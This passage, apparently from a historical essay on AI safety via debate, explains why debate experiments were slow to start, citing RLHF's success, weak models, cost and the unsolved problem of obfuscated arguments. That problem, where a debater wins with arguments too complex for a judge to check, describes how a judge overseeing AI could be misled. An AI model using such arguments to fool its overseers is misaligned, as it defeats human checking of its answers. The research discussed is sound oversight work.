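None of the three researchers gives the success of RLHF as his own reason for the delay. Michael comes closest when he says that debate should be used for hard tasks "once the models are strong enough for this to matter", which implies that it mattered less for some time. RLHF's success also explains the delay better at the large AI companies than at Ought or New York University, neither of which had a chatbot business that could rely on ordinary ratings.

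Companies may have been using part of the idea without calling it debate. Irving believes that, since the first reasoning models, companies have trained models on their critiques of their own results, as well as on tasks a program can score. He said he did not know this for certain, because he was not working at a company during that time. In 2022 he told Filan he was fairly confident that models would end up critiquing themselves, but less sure what rules they would follow.

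### The participants' explanations

The people who did the work gave different reasons for the delay at different times. In 2019, Irving thought the state of language models might make it necessary to start with people. In 2022, he said he was still building the parts. In 2023, Bowman said his group had used human debaters because models were not reliable enough to be interesting. Bowman's reason explains the lack of good debates between models before 2023, but not the lack of debates between people.

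By 2024 models could debate, but they were still poor debaters and judges. Michael therefore thought training them would take a great deal of human feedback, which only a large organisation could easily pay for. He also said it was hard to reduce the risk by running smaller experiments first. Bowman had advised waiting for better models in the case of GPQA, while Michael thought the next step was to spend more on existing models. They were discussing different experiments, so both may have been right.

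In 2026, researchers who had begun to train models through debate complained that most published experiments with language models had used old, weak ones. They also knew of no published work that trained debaters free to choose their own position. Kenton and colleagues published such work that August. On this account, good enough models existed but researchers were slow to use them. Some of this delay is unavoidable, since a careful study takes months and its models are old by the time it appears.

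Irving's view that year was less favourable. He said the models' accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a debate. Current models can handle a solution and one objection, which is most of what researchers have trained them to do, but they may still be unable to manage the long exchanges in the 2018 theory.

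He also put more weight on the conceptual problem than Bowman or Michael did. In August 2026 he said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He had helped to write the paper on prover-estimator debate, but that protocol can reject sound arguments that depend on every step. He expected the problem to affect constitutional AI too. He said he had not fully understood it until a couple of years earlier, although he had hired Barnes to run the experiments that uncovered it.

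Bowman had found a way to proceed without a solution to obfuscated arguments. He wanted judges to give a confident verdict only when they had seen and checked a complete argument, and to leave the question open otherwise. If even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, he said, "we're stuck". His approach gives up the most ambitious part of the 2018 proposal, which was meant to cover arguments too large for anyone to read in full. It also meant that his group could run its experiments without waiting for theorists to make progress, so the missing theory is a poor explanation for the timing of those experiments.
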